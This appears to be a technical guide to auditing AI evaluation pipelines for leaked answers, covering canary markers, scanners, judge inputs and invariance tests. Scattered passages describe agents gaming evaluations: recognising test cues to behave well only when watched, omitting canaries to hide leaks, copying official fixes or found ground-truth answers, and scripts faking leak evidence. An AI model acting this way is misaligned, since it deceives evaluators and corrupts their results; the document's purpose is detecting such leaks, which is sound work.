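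A marker is more dangerous when the software accepts it but it changes the score. If the reference answer becomes "90 days w8ct4nzh7rkq3xmd" and the judge looks for an exact match, every correct answer fails. A language-model judge may accept the correct answer anyway, or it may mark the actor down for omitting a code that the rubric seems to require. False facts used as markers are worse, because a judge might treat them as true.

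Removing the marker just before the judge reads the text avoids this, but the judge can't then carry the marker into its rationale, which is one of the routes the audit is supposed to check. It is better to have the judge score the same finished answers with and without markers. If the verdicts differ more than they do between two unmarked runs, the markers are affecting the judge's scoring.

Some evidence suggests that random strings are fairly harmless to the models that read them. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* compares them to stack canaries, which are values in a program's memory that the program never uses unless something has gone wrong. In exploratory tests, random strings in retrieved documents behaved the same way and did not disrupt the model's normal work. However, a model may pay more attention to a string in a rubric than to one in a background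 document.

An actor may also recognize from a marker that it is in a test. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) lists formatting artifacts among the cues that distinguish an evaluation from real use, and argues that a model could use any reliable cue to behave well only when someone is checking. Santos-Grueiro's experiments involve flattery, hidden triggers and data leakage, so we can only guess how much a 16-character string gives away. Making the marker look like an ordinary reference number is an easy way to reduce the risk. Alpay and Alpay use markers such as "BETA_CANARY_0012", which are easy to read in a log but are obviously canaries, and anyone who has seen one can guess the next.

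An actor reads these markers only if something has already leaked, so reading them can't affect a clean run. In a leaky run, an actor that recognizes a canary might leave it out of its notes while keeping the answer, and the auditor would then miss the leak's next step.

### Test data, live runs and unmarked controls

A team can put markers in its real data or in a small dataset made for the audit. Nobody needs the scores from the audit dataset, so the auditor can replace whole fields in it. Grynets and colleagues, for example, fill every ground-truth cell with a sentinel. Such a test is small enough to run after every code change.

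The reference answer can also be a fresh random string that appears nowhere in the permitted material, as in Singh's benchmark. An actor that produces the string must have obtained it through a leak, so the case is unpassable without one. Wahi plants unpassable cases among ordinary ones so that a perfect score on the whole suite triggers an automatic check for leaks before anyone trusts the result.

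Test data may not follow the same routes as real data. A leak might occur only when a document is long enough to need splitting, or when a tool fails and returns an error message that includes the whole record. Live runs cover such cases, but their markers can affect real scores and remain in real logs. A sensible compromise is to run the dedicated test after every change and occasionally put markers in the free-text fields of live runs, once the comparison of verdicts has shown they do no harm.

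Singh used a dedicated canary test to check that agents could not reach the answers. An earlier audit had found that agents could read files outside their workspace, including the hidden tests, so Singh discarded the first set of results as evidence and moved the agents into containers. The new test plants a canary outside the container and confirms that neither the agent nor the model that maintains its memory can reach it. It also checks that both still work, because the canary would be equally unreachable if nothing in the container ran.

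Either kind of test benefits from a second run without the marker. Alpay and Alpay paired every marked run with a control that had the same request and permitted content. They subtracted the rate at which the marker appeared in the controls from the rate in the marked runs, so that a model that happens to produce the string unprompted wouldn't count as leaking it. The marker never appeared in the 288 controls, so the subtraction changed nothing.

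A long random string is very unlikely to appear by chance, so an auditor who finds one in a control run should suspect leftover data or a scanner error. The control matters more for short markers and meaning-based ones, because it measures the natural rate that the auditor has to subtract. For every type of marker, it also provides a set of scores without markers to compare with the marked ones.

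AgentSecBench also shows why an auditor should search what the model reads as well as what it writes. In one of its tests, the prompt includes another customer's record, which contains a canary. With no defense, the canary was in the prompt in all 16 marked runs, but the models repeated it in only 3, so a search of the replies alone would have missed the other 13 leaks. Wrapping the record in labels that said it was only data raised the number of runs in which the models repeated the canary to 9.

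## Scanning prompts, logs and judge inputs

A scan that finds no markers is evidence of a clean pipeline only if it searched the text the model read and could have detected a marker there. A scan of the wrong file also finds nothing. The auditor therefore has to decide where to copy text out of the pipeline and how loosely to match it, then test the scan itself.

### Where to capture the text

Most pipelines build a prompt from a template, which is a fixed text with slots for the task, the retrieved documents and so on. For task 57, the lease question, the template might be:

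```
You are reviewing a lease. Answer the question.
Question: {task.question}
Relevant passages: {search_results}
Notes from earlier rounds: {memory}
```

Prompt templates are easy to search because they sit in the code repository, but they don't include the retrieved text that is added when the prompt is filled in. Suppose someone built the search index from a folder that also held the rubrics. The rubric for task 57 closely matches a question about notice periods, so the search returns it, and the model receives "Criterion k7m2xq9tr4wz8hcn: the answer gives the notice period as 90 days". The marker is in the filled-in prompt but not in the template, so a scan of the template misses the leak.

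The best place to capture prompts is the body of the request to the model provider. A wrapper around the network client can save every request, including retries and calls that a software library makes by itself. Logging inside the prompt builder misses anything added later, such as tool descriptions or conversation history.

Truncation is a reason to save an earlier copy of the prompt as well. A pipeline that shortens prompts to fit a limit may cut off the marker but leave "90 days" in place. It may also cut off the whole leak in this run but leave it in when the lease is shorter. A marker that appears only in the copy from before truncation still shows that leaked text can get into the prompt, even though the marker did not reach the model this time.

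Pipelines with several models need a capture at every hand-off. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, test whether language models can build working AI agents for businesses. A coordinating model writes instructions for a second model, which writes the code. They searched for the literal name of a data field that the finished program had to read. In 29 of 126 builds that needed the field, the coordinator had the name but never passed it on, and the resulting code did not read the field. Models will probably drop a meaningless canary string at least as often as a name that the work depends on. An auditor who captures only the last request in a chain could therefore miss a canary that was dropped at the first hand-off, even though the answer next to it was passed on.

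The actor reads much more than its prompt, so the scan needs other sources too:

| Source | What to save | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests | Every request body, and the text before truncation | Retries, sub-agents, a backup provider |
| Files | Everything the actor can open, at the start and end of the run | File names, temporary files, text inside PDFs and archives |
| Tools | Results and arguments | Arguments, which often bypass text filters |
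| Caches and memory | All stored entries | Old entries that this run did not load |
| Error messages | The full text | Messages that include the whole failed record |
| Traces and logs | Every record that a later step can read | Detailed debugging logs |

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a prototype to detect agents leaking passwords and other credentials. It scans ordinary replies but not tool arguments, which they call a severe blind spot because many real agents use credentials mainly in tool calls. File names can also leak information. Srivastava's team gives the agent its log files one at a time instead of the whole folder, because the name of a neighboring file would reveal that the customer the agent interviews is a simulation.

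The scan should also join text that the software has split. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations in which a secret leaks a little at a time. Searching each reply separately for the secret detected none of them, and searching for planted credentials detected 6%. Streamed replies and log files with a size limit can also split a marker, even in an ordinary pipeline where no attacker is spreading out a secret.

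### Five ways to match

The scan can start with the strictest kind of match and add looser ones:

```
function scan(text, markers, depth = 0):
    # 1. Exact match for all markers in one pass
    report(find_all(markers, text))

    # 2. Match after normalizing
    plain = standardize_unicode(text)
    plain = lower_case(plain)
    plain = remove_spaces_and_invisible_characters(plain)
    report(find_all(markers, plain))

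    # 3. Match after decoding, starting from the original text
    if depth < 3:
        for block in encoded_blocks(text):
            scan(decode(block), markers, depth + 1)

    # 4. Near match
    for place, marker in find_pieces(markers, plain):
        if similarity(window_around(place), marker) >= 0.85:
            report_near_match(place, marker)

# 5. Separately, a model reads whole transcripts
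for transcript in transcripts:
    if reviewer_model(transcript) >= 2:
        send_to_person(transcript)
```

**Exact match.** The Aho-Corasick algorithm combines all 800 markers into one search tree, so the text is read once instead of 800 times. This step finds every marker that software copied unchanged, which probably covers most leaks caused by programming mistakes.

Normalizing text before scanning reverses changes made by other software, such as converting it to capitals, breaking long lines or substituting a different Unicode version of the same character. Removing all whitespace is better than reducing each run to a single space, because a line break in the middle of a marker would otherwise leave a space that hides it. Standard Unicode normalization does not convert between a Latin "a" and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, so catching such substitutions requires a separate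 table of look-alikes.

**Decoding.** Attachments and tool results are often encoded in Base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A marker looks different in Base64, and its encoded form depends on where it starts in the file. The scanner can decode each block it recognizes or add the three possible encoded forms of every marker to the exact search. For a 16-character marker, at least 20 characters of each form stay the same regardless of the surrounding text, which is enough for a match. This step must use the original text because Base64 is case-sensitive and normalizing removes case differences.

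**Near match.** Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. A scanner that accepts up to two edits will recognize a marker that a model copied slightly wrong. Comparing every marker with every position in a billion characters would take 800 billion comparisons. The scanner can avoid most of them by dividing each marker into three pieces and searching for exact copies of the pieces. Two edits can damage at most two pieces, so at least one stays intact. In random text of that length, the search would leave only about 48,000 places to check.

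**Reading for meaning.** If a model writes "three months" for "90 days" and drops the marker, no string search will find the leak. Another model can read the transcript and judge whether the actor had the answer. This is the only step of the five that produces many false alarms when the markers are long and random:

| Step | What it adds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Unchanged copies | 7 × 10^-13 expected in a billion characters |
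| Normalizing | Changed capitals, spacing and Unicode forms | About the same |
| Decoding | Base64, hexadecimal and compressed text | Slightly more, because there is more text |
| Near match | Up to two wrong characters | About 8 × 10^-8 expected |
| Model review | Paraphrases and unmarked answers | 5% to 16% of clean transcripts in the test described below |

The first four rows assume the 800 markers of 16 symbols from the earlier example. If two wrong characters are accepted, about 116,000 different strings match each marker, but the expected number of false alarms is still far below one. Accepting four wrong characters would raise that number to about 0.001.

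Chauhan and Revankar compared three matching methods on prompts designed to extract credentials from a small model. They scored each with F1, which combines the share of leaks a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Exact-text search scored 0.51, fuzzy matching 0.62, and comparing meanings numerically 0.79. Their false-alarm rates were 8%, 11% and 9%, which would be much too high for a pipeline audit but probably don't apply to random markers. In a separate test in the same paper, searching only for planted credentials raised no false alarms but detected just 30% of attacks.

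### Choosing a threshold for near matches

*AgentFairBench*, which measures whether AI agents treat people differently by race and gender, gives an unusually complete description of a near-match detector. The detector searches leaderboard submissions for the benchmark's canary token. The same method would work on actor prompts during a run, though the detector doesn't inspect them.

The benchmark's token has 28 characters, made up of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six hexadecimal digits. The detector first ignores capitals, reduces runs of spaces to one, and looks for the token exactly. If that fails, it slides a 28-character window along the text and calculates

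similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string).

It keeps the highest value and flags the submission if this reaches 0.85. Four edits give 1 − 4/28 = 0.857, which is just enough, and five give 0.821, which isn't:

| Text in the submission | Edits | Similarity | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in small letters | 0 | 1.00 | Yes, by the exact search |
| Both hyphens replaced by spaces | 2 | 0.93 | Yes |
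| Four wrong characters | 4 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Five wrong characters | 5 | 0.82 | No |
| All six digits missing | 6 | 0.79 | No |

The detector tolerates four wrong characters but only two extra ones, because its window is fixed. An extra character in the middle of the token usually counts as two edits, since it also pushes the token's last character out of the window.

To measure false alarms, the team ran the detector on 528 strings (68,056 characters in total) from prompts that had never contained the token. It flagged none, and the highest similarity was 0.308. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, but the gap between 0.308 and the 0.85 threshold is more reassuring than the count. Chauhan and Revankar use a set of clean texts like this to choose the threshold, setting it so that a chosen share of them, such as 99%, falls below it.

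The paper also includes a calculation that the token would appear by chance about 1.9 × 10^-22 times in a trillion characters. This assumes that all 28 characters are random, but 22 of them are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. The team says to trust the measured rate instead. If someone wrote the readable part and made up the six digits, about one attempt in 20 would match at least two of the real digits in the right places, and the detector would flag it.

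A shared readable part causes a bigger problem in a pipeline audit with hundreds of markers, because the auditor can't tell from a near match which record leaked. With 16-character markers, a similarity threshold of 0.85 allows two edits. "BETA_CANARY_0012" and "BETA_CANARY_0013" differ by only one, so their similarity is 0.94 and each matches the other. Fully random markers don't have this problem.

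### Why searching for "ground truth" finds so much

Each *AppSci-Bench* task has to pass four checks before anyone runs a scored test on it. First, the task is scanned for leaks and a person reads the results. Second, the team must close every leak found. Third, the agent must not recognize the older benchmark the task came from. Fourth, no file supplied in advance may answer the questions the agent is supposed to ask the simulated customer.

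The leak scan searches the event log, the record of calls to the model and a snapshot of the files available to the agent. It looks for strings that suggest a private file, a pointer to the evaluation data or leaked context. Srivastava and colleagues deliberately made the scan oversensitive, and it produced 348 hits across seven tasks. People read every hit in context and found no real leaks.

One phrase it flagged was "ground truth". The agents in this benchmark write their own test cases as they work, and programmers normally call the expected answers to such cases "ground truth". The paper doesn't give the number of hits from this phrase, but an agent working properly will use testing vocabulary, and the more it writes, the more false hits it will produce. The string k7m2xq9tr4wz8hcn has no everyday use, so a longer transcript barely changes its false-alarm rate.

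Reading 348 hits at five minutes each would also take 29 hours, and a reader who has dismissed 300 in a row may not check the next one carefully.

Still, phrase searches work well on text that would not normally contain the phrase. The agent in *AppSci-Bench* gets a shortened version of the task's configuration file, without fields such as the evaluation data and the model solution. Another scan then checks this version for signs of private content and stops the run if it finds any. The name of a private field in this file almost certainly means that the shortening failed, whereas the same words could appear in an agent's notes for many reasons.

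Searches for real answers fall in between. For example, *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) flagged 0.44% of the hints that one model wrote for another as containing the correct answer.

### Having a model read the transcripts

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* measured how well models find exposed answers. It found some leaks that any marker search would have missed. In one task, an agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. Instead, it read the labels in the plotting program's code without running anything. In another, an agent was supposed to fix a software bug but copied the official fix, including the comments, from the project's version history.

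The team had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,081 transcripts from five benchmarks and rate each on the 0-to-3 scale described earlier, with 2 or more counting as a leak. People then checked 333 of the transcripts. They chose more of the flagged ones than a random sample would contain, because leaks were rare, and corrected the results for this afterwards:

| Reviewer | Leaks found | Clean transcripts passed | Alarms that were correct |
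|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% |
| Flagged by either | 75% | 80% | 37% |
| Average of both ratings, rounded down | 39% | 96% | 64% |

Even together, the two models missed a quarter of the leaks. Newer models would probably do better, and the team calls its results a lower bound because it made little effort to optimize the scanners.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common leaks are. The figures for GPT-5.4 imply that about 13% of these transcripts contained a leak. In a pipeline where only 1% of transcripts contain one, 10 out of 1,000 would have leaks. GPT-5.4 would find 7 of them and falsely flag about 158 others, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct.

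Performance also varied with the task. The models flagged almost every transcript from a benchmark about attacking websites, probably because that task involves looking for restricted information. A reviewer needs to know what the actor was allowed to do, so an auditor can include the relevant part of the audit table in the reviewer's instructions.

The human labels in this study may also be biased, because the people who checked the 333 transcripts could see the models' ratings. On an earlier set labeled without the ratings visible, GPT-5.4 found 53% of the leaks and Sonnet found 47%. But the two sets came from partly different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the ratings.

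An auditor should use model review to choose transcripts for people to read. Model review can catch leaks that the markers can't, but a review that flags nothing is much weaker evidence that there was no leak than a working marker scan with no hits.

### What the judge must not receive

The judge is supposed to see the rubric and the reference answer, so a scan of its requests should find their markers. But some information can bias a judge or make a test of it meaningless, and this needs its own rows in the audit table:

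| Field | Judge grading the actor | Judge being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | Expected | Expected |
| Label with the correct verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Name of the system that did the work | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Private notes on how the case was made | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Teams often test a judge on work that people have already labeled with the correct verdict. If the label reaches the judge, the judge's agreement with people doesn't show that it judges well. The sentinels in the database-specification benchmark check for this leak, since the models it tests also act as judges when they look for defects. If the label is only pass or fail, a marker in a neighboring text field will at least catch code that sends the judge the whole record.

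In comparisons, a judge may favor an answer if the request shows that it came from the new prompt, and a model may favor its own answers. To test whether system names reach the judge, the auditor can give each system a random marker as its internal name for one run. The software will then use the marker wherever it normally uses the name, including in metadata and in folder names, which can easily reach the judge through file paths. The auditor can then scan the judge's requests for the markers. This test won't detect a model that mentions its own name in an answer, because that name comes from training, not the pipeline.

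Construction notes record details such as a case's intended difficulty or the error planted in a document. *AgentFairBench* writes each case to a target difficulty, and the team found two titles that stated it. They rewrote both before release because the titles would have given the model the answer. A marker in the difficulty field would have missed this, because the titles stated the difficulty in ordinary words. Knowing the purpose of a study can also bias a judge. The team did not tell the hiring, lending and medical triage professionals who reviewed its cases that the study was about fairness.

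A judge can work well with less information. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether a program was secure 88% of the time when given a record of the program running, compared with 61% when given its source code. The system also withholds tests, reference solutions, labels and expected outputs from the model that writes the attacks. Putting a canary in each of those fields would be a simple way to confirm that none of them reach that model.

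### Checking that the scan works

A *positive control* is a leak that the auditor makes on purpose to check that the scan finds it. Every sink needs one except the judge's requests, which should already contain markers that serve the same purpose. If the scan can't find the rubric's marker in those requests, either the capture or the search is broken.

A control tests only the steps after the point where the marker is inserted. If the auditor pastes a marker into a saved log, finding it shows that matching works but not that the pipeline captures the right text. A better control is to make a test copy of the prompt builder include a marked rubric, because this also tests capture. Putting a marked document in the search index tests retrieval, prompt building, capture and matching together.

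The controls should also include damaged markers. The auditor can write one in capitals, break another across two lines, encode a third in Base64 and change two characters in a fourth, then check that the expected step finds each one. *AgentFairBench* measured its detector's false alarms but reports no test on damaged markers, so only calculations support the detector's ability to find them.

The number of controls limits what the auditor can conclude. If the scan finds 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 100 out of 100, the limit falls to 3%. Real leaks are usually too rare to provide that many cases. The transcript study estimated that a reasonably good measurement of the share of leaks found would take about 100 confirmed cases, which would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% had leaks. It had only 62 confirmed cases of exposed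 answers.

Planted leaks take much less work, although they may be easier to find than real ones. The same study planted some by altering tasks and prompts while developing its scanners, but left them out of the reported results. It also helps to have someone other than the scanner's programmer design some of the leaks, since programmers tend to test for mistakes they have already thought of.

If the scan misses a control, the auditor can't report the affected sink as clean. The security system just mentioned discards attacks that didn't properly test the program, and if no attacks remain, it records "no evidence" instead of "secure". An audit should do the same. It should also repeat the controls regularly, because an update to the provider's software can break the capture without anyone noticing.

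Control markers need their own entries in the registry. Otherwise, a control left behind in a cache could look like a real leak several runs later.

### When the scanner causes the leak

A scan report that gives the registry number instead of the marker can still leak the answer, because many search tools print some of the text around each match so that a person can judge it. The text around the marker for task 57 is "the answer gives the notice period as 90 days".

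Automated tests can also spread answers. When a test fails because a prompt contains a marker, the testing software often prints the whole prompt in its error message. The message goes into a build log, which a coding agent may later read to find out why the test failed. A reviewing model can spread answers too, since its explanation of a leak will often quote what leaked.

If the scanner saves any of this in the run's folder, an optimizer that reads the folder before the next round will receive it. The next scan will then find a marker in the adaptive prompt and correctly report a leak that the audit itself caused.

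*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes a system whose attack scripts sometimes open a file containing a canary, print the canary and falsely report that the program under test leaked it. Before accepting a result, the system checks that the script doesn't perform the sensitive operation itself and that the evidence came from the program. These checks, and another for scripts that replace the program they claim to attack, rejected 11.39% of the scripts in one set of experiments.

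A pipeline auditor can similarly record which process wrote each file. A hit in a file that the scanner wrote points to a fault in the audit. The obvious fix is to exclude the scanner's folder from the search, but this only hides the problem if the actor or optimizer can still open the folder. The reports should go somewhere that no part of the pipeline can read, and each entry can be very short:

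```
entry 412 | run 3 | adaptive_prompt_04.txt | character 1882 | exact match
```

A person with access to the registry and the captured files can find everything else from this line.

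## Tests for leaks that carry no marker

A marker search can't find a leaked answer that has been separated from its marker. Some fields can't hold a marker, such as a label that must be "pass" or "fail", and models often drop a marker when they reword the text around it. An auditor can still find many of these leaks with an *invariance test*, changing the hidden information and checking whether anything the actor reads also changes.

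### Changing the answer and comparing what the actor reads

The reference answer for task 57, the lease question, is "90 days". The auditor runs the pipeline and saves everything the actor reads, then changes the answer to "45 days" and runs it again. Suppose the prompts are identical except for one line, which reads "Category: long notice" in the first run and "Category: medium notice" in the second. The lease and the question are the same in both runs, so some script must be deriving the category from the reference answer. A marker search would find nothing, and a person reading either prompt alone would probably see nothing wrong.

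To state the test formally, let *x* be the permitted material, *s* the judge-only information, and *r* everything else that can vary between runs, such as random seeds. If *I*(*x*, *s*, *r*) is the complete text that the actor reads, the pipeline has no leak when

*I*(*x*, *s*, *r*) = *I*(*x*, *s′*, *r*)

for every pair of values *s* and *s′*.

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in computer security in 1982, and it has since spread to other fields. For example, *General Ramified Recurrence and Polynomial-time Completeness* (2022) proves a version of it for a small programming language, showing that certain results never depend on certain kinds of variable.

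An auditor can't try every possible value, so the choice of changes matters. Shuffling labels among the records is a weak choice when most labels are the same. If 20 of 26 records are defective, a random shuffle leaves about 64% of records with the same clean or defective label, so those labels go untested. Flipping every label is better. For longer answers, the auditor should also try a replacement of a different length, since a long answer could push other text out of a prompt that has a size limit.

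### Keeping everything else the same

The comparison works only if nothing else changes between the runs. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) considers running a security test of an agent twice with different hash seeds. A hash seed is a random number that can affect the order in which software stores items. This kind of change should not affect a benchmark's verdict on any case. If the server that runs the model is deterministic, the two verdicts must be equal. If its replies vary even when the input is the same, only the distribution of verdicts has to stay the same, and detecting a change in that distribution takes many runs.

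A pipeline auditor can avoid statistical tests by fixing the seeds and the clock and replaying stored model replies. It helps to file each reply under a hash, or short fingerprint, of the request that produced it. If changing the hidden answer alters a request, the software finds no stored reply and stops. This catches leaks into the optimizer as well as the actor, and it shows where the hidden information first got through.

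The judge needs different treatment because its requests are supposed to contain the answer, so they will change between runs. Replaying its old replies would hide a leak, because a rationale such as "the actor wrote 60 days, but the lease requires 90" would be the same in both runs and the auditor wouldn't notice if it reached the optimizer. The auditor should count the rationale as judge-only information and replace it with different text in the second run.

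Running the unchanged pipeline twice before the real test is also useful, because any difference between the two runs comes from something the auditor forgot to hold constant, such as a timestamp in the prompt. Adding a deliberate leak then confirms that the comparison can detect one, as positive controls do for a marker scan.

### Exempting permitted feedback

If the actor answers "90 days" and the auditor changes the reference answer to "45 days", the actor's score falls from 1 to 0. The pipeline is allowed to pass the score on, so the next prompt may change for a legitimate reason.

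Computer security has the same problem, since a useful program usually has to reveal something about its secrets. Alpay and Alpay describe how later work on noninterference added explicitly permitted flows, and they include an "allowed leakage function" in their own version for agents. For a pipeline, let *F*(*s*) be the feedback that the judge may send when the hidden information is *s* and the actor's work stays the same. The requirement becomes:

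if *F*(*s*) = *F*(*s′*), then *I*(*x*, *s*, *r*) = *I*(*x*, *s′*, *r*).

The hidden information may affect the actor's inputs only through the permitted feedback. One way to test this is to change the hidden information without changing the score. For example, an answer of "60 days" is wrong whether the reference answer is 90 or 45 days, so the actor's prompts should match in both cases.

Alternatively, the auditor can let the judge calculate the new score and then replace it with the old one before the pipeline passes the score on. The software should first check that the new feedback has the permitted form, for example a single 0 or 1. Otherwise the substitution could hide a message such as "off by 30 days".

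The exemption should cover only the score, not the whole message or file that contains it. Even then, the test doesn't measure how much the permitted scores reveal, so an actor that can resubmit answers until one is accepted will still pass the test.

### The database-specification benchmark

Grynets and colleagues combined a marker search with an invariance test in their benchmark for models that look for defects in database specifications. Each record pairs 4 to 29 lines of database code with a description of one to three sentences. The records cover 19 measures of quality, such as whether the description includes something invented or leaves out a step. Each measure has 6 clean records and 20 with one deliberate defect, in ten categories.

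The team strictly isolated the ground truth after finding that the record identifiers revealed the labels. The marker search checks the requests, logs and output tables for the ground-truth sentinels. The invariance test rewrites all the labels and checks that the requests and the models' outputs stay identical byte for byte.

The requests should be easy to keep identical, since each one depends only on the permitted fields and fixed instructions. The outputs are harder to keep identical. Even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's replies, the replies from three runs differed on 6 of 247 records for GPT-4o, 3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The output check presumably uses stored or dummy replies, because live ones would sometimes differ even without a leak.

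### How an old identifier can pass both tests

These tests could still have missed the leak that prompted them. Suppose a script generated a record's identifier, "invented-entity-07", from its label when the team built the dataset. The auditor now puts a sentinel in the label cell, but the identifier is in another column and doesn't change. The request includes the identifier and not the label cell, so it contains no sentinel and the marker search finds nothing. Rewriting the label to "clean" doesn't change the identifier either, so the two requests are identical and the invariance test passes, although both contain the original label.

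The tests can catch the leak only if the auditor reruns the script that makes the identifiers after changing the labels:

| Identifier | Sentinel search | Label change |
|---|---|---|
| Made earlier and not rebuilt | Misses the leak | Misses the leak |
| Rebuilt, copies the label's text | Finds it | Finds it |
| Rebuilt, turns the label into a code such as C or D | Misses it | Finds it |

Grynets and colleagues don't have to rely on the tests for this leak, because they stopped sending identifiers to the models.

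The same problem affects anything that software or people derived from an answer before the test began, such as file names, search indexes, saved summaries and the order of the records. An auditor should change the earliest copy of the hidden information and rebuild everything that depends on it. No script can rebuild a title that a person wrote with the answer in mind, so someone has to read the titles.

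Machine-learning researchers use the name "permutation test" for a different test. *PRAISE* (2026) describes a version in which the researcher shuffles the training labels and retrains the model, which should then do no better than chance. A score well above chance suggests that information about the labels is still leaking. The database benchmark's test instead compares the text of requests and needs no training.

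*bioLeak* (2026) used a faster version of the classical test that skips retraining, keeps the original predictions and shuffles only the labels. Retraining in every trial would have raised the running time from about 75 minutes to more than 100 hours. Without retraining, the test detects any association between predictions and labels, including the one that an accurate model with no leak should produce. Even with retraining, the test could miss a leak from an old identifier, because the identifier would no longer match the shuffled labels and the score would fall to chance as expected.

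### When the permitted text gives away the label

Grynets and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't read the specifications. It counts the characters in each one and reports a defect if the number is below a threshold. They chose a threshold for each measure on half of the records and tested it on the other half:

| Method | Defective records found | Clean records accepted | Balanced accuracy |
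|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 188 of 190 | 43 of 57 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 189 of 190 | 45 of 57 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 of 190 | 35 of 57 | 0.81 |
| Length threshold | 182 of 190 | 46 of 57 | 0.88 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on defective and clean records. Statistical tests found no significant difference between any of the models and the length rule. GPT-4o was right on 18 records that the rule got wrong, and wrong on 15 that the rule got right.

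The rule works because the team created many defects by deleting information, which shortened the descriptions. Across all the records, it accepted all 6 clean descriptions for each of the measures about missing steps and data, but only 3 of 6 for the measure about invented entities, where a defect doesn't shorten the text.

No invariance test on the labels would find a leak in the description, because the description is a permitted input and stays the same when the label changes. The software is working correctly, and the problem is in the data. An auditor can look for such leaks by trying to predict the labels from features that shouldn't matter, such as length or position in the file. If these predictions are much better than chance, a high score doesn't show that the actor did the task. Grynets and colleagues recommend matching clean and defective records for length.

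The models could do some things that the length rule can't, such as identify the category of a defect. Their findings included the correct category for 84% to 92% of the defective records. But for one measure, which concerns inconsistent terms, the list of permitted categories given to the models named the terms themselves, so the models already had candidate answers.

### Three tests in a robot system

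In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study robots that learn unstated rules from feedback. For example, a robot puts a drink beside a laptop near the edge of a table, and someone says "Not there." The robot has to work out whether to avoid the laptop or the edge. A hidden rule determines which actions are acceptable, and the component that chooses actions, called a provider, must not see it. The team ran three tests for leaks before producing any test results:

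| Test | What must hold | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel replacement | Decisions stay bit-identical when sentinels replace the private fields | Private information that the provider receives but that doesn't affect these decisions |
| Import check | The provider's code does not import the label generator, the rule evaluator or the loader for the test bank | Answers that other code passes in as ordinary data |
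| Prefix invariance | Decisions up to a given job stay the same when everything after it is randomized | Leaks from the current job or earlier ones |

The sentinel test uses sentinel strings, but it is an invariance test because it compares decisions and doesn't search for the strings. Comparing decisions is weaker than comparing inputs because a provider might receive the hidden rule and still make the same choice, in which case the leak would matter only in some later situation. The import check partly makes up for this because it can find a forbidden connection in code that never runs during the test.

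Prefix invariance is a useful test for any system that learns over time. In the loop with 200 tasks, an auditor could replace all the material for round 4 and check that the prompts in rounds 1 to 3 stay the same. A difference would show that information from round 4 had reached an earlier round. This can happen when a program calculates an average over the whole dataset and uses it from the first round.

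The three tests covered the providers in the first studies, but providers in later studies had only study-specific checks. For one comparison with the rule-learning program Popper, the team checked that the software loaded the right classes and that short trial runs were equivalent. The import check also doesn't cover one rule-learning provider, whose module imports code that can load the evaluator's data. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of label leakage but state that coverage is uneven. An audit report should list which components each test covered, since a clean result for one provider is weak evidence about another that uses different code.

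### Comparing the record of a whole run

Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, extend the invariance test to everything an agent does. Eureka builds specialized agents for long research tasks. If such a system rediscovers a known result, someone has to show that the known result didn't guide it. The paper gives conditions under which the answer can't influence the run:

- The agent's decision rule does not take the answer as an input.
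- The agent cannot reach the answer files, feedback based on them, or later sources that reveal the answer.
- Given the same history and the same action, the agent sees the same thing whatever the answer is.
- The system decides when to end the protected part of the run using only what it has seen so far.

The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. Two runs with different hidden answers start in the same way. If they have matched so far, the agent chooses its next action by the same rule in both and then receives the same observation, so they still match after that step. If chance plays a part, each sequence of actions and observations has the same probability under both hidden answers. If every random source is fixed, the two runs are identical.

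To audit a run, the auditor replaces the hidden answer, repeats the run with the same seeds, and compares hashes of the entire record up to the end of the protected part. If the hashes differ, either a condition failed or something random wasn't fixed. Equal hashes are weaker evidence. By the theorem, isolated runs match, but a run that isn't isolated can also match if the answer affects it only for values that the auditor didn't try.

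Saving a hash for each step shows where the runs diverged, which a single hash doesn't. It also lets the auditor compare long runs without copying their contents into another log.

The guarantee fails if the agent can search the web and the pages it finds depend on the answer. *Glasseek* (2026) documents this in search agents. In one case, an agent looking for a specialty food shop got a search result that displayed "Ground Truth Answer: Churreria El Moro". The result came from a research paper that discussed the question, and the agent then asked its page reader to find the ground-truth answer in the PDF. In another, an agent found a published record of a different agent solving the same question.

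The hash comparison could easily miss this leak. The auditor can change the answer on the team's own computers but not in a paper on someone else's website. The agent would find the old answer in both runs, so the hashes would match. Live search results also change for unrelated reasons, so the hashes might differ even when nothing has leaked.

Wong and colleagues conclude that isolation requires limiting sources and checking search queries, not just removing the answer from the prompt. An auditor could also give the agent a fixed collection of web pages and change every copy of the answer in it. This would miss any copies the auditor didn't recognize, but it would make the two runs comparable.

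The test also can't detect what happened before the run. If the developers chose the agent's design because it did well on the hidden answers, the finished agent can pass the test without reading any of them. The best protection that Wong and colleagues describe is to publish the agent's design, then test it on a result that nobody knew when the design was published.

### Cases that no honest answer should pass

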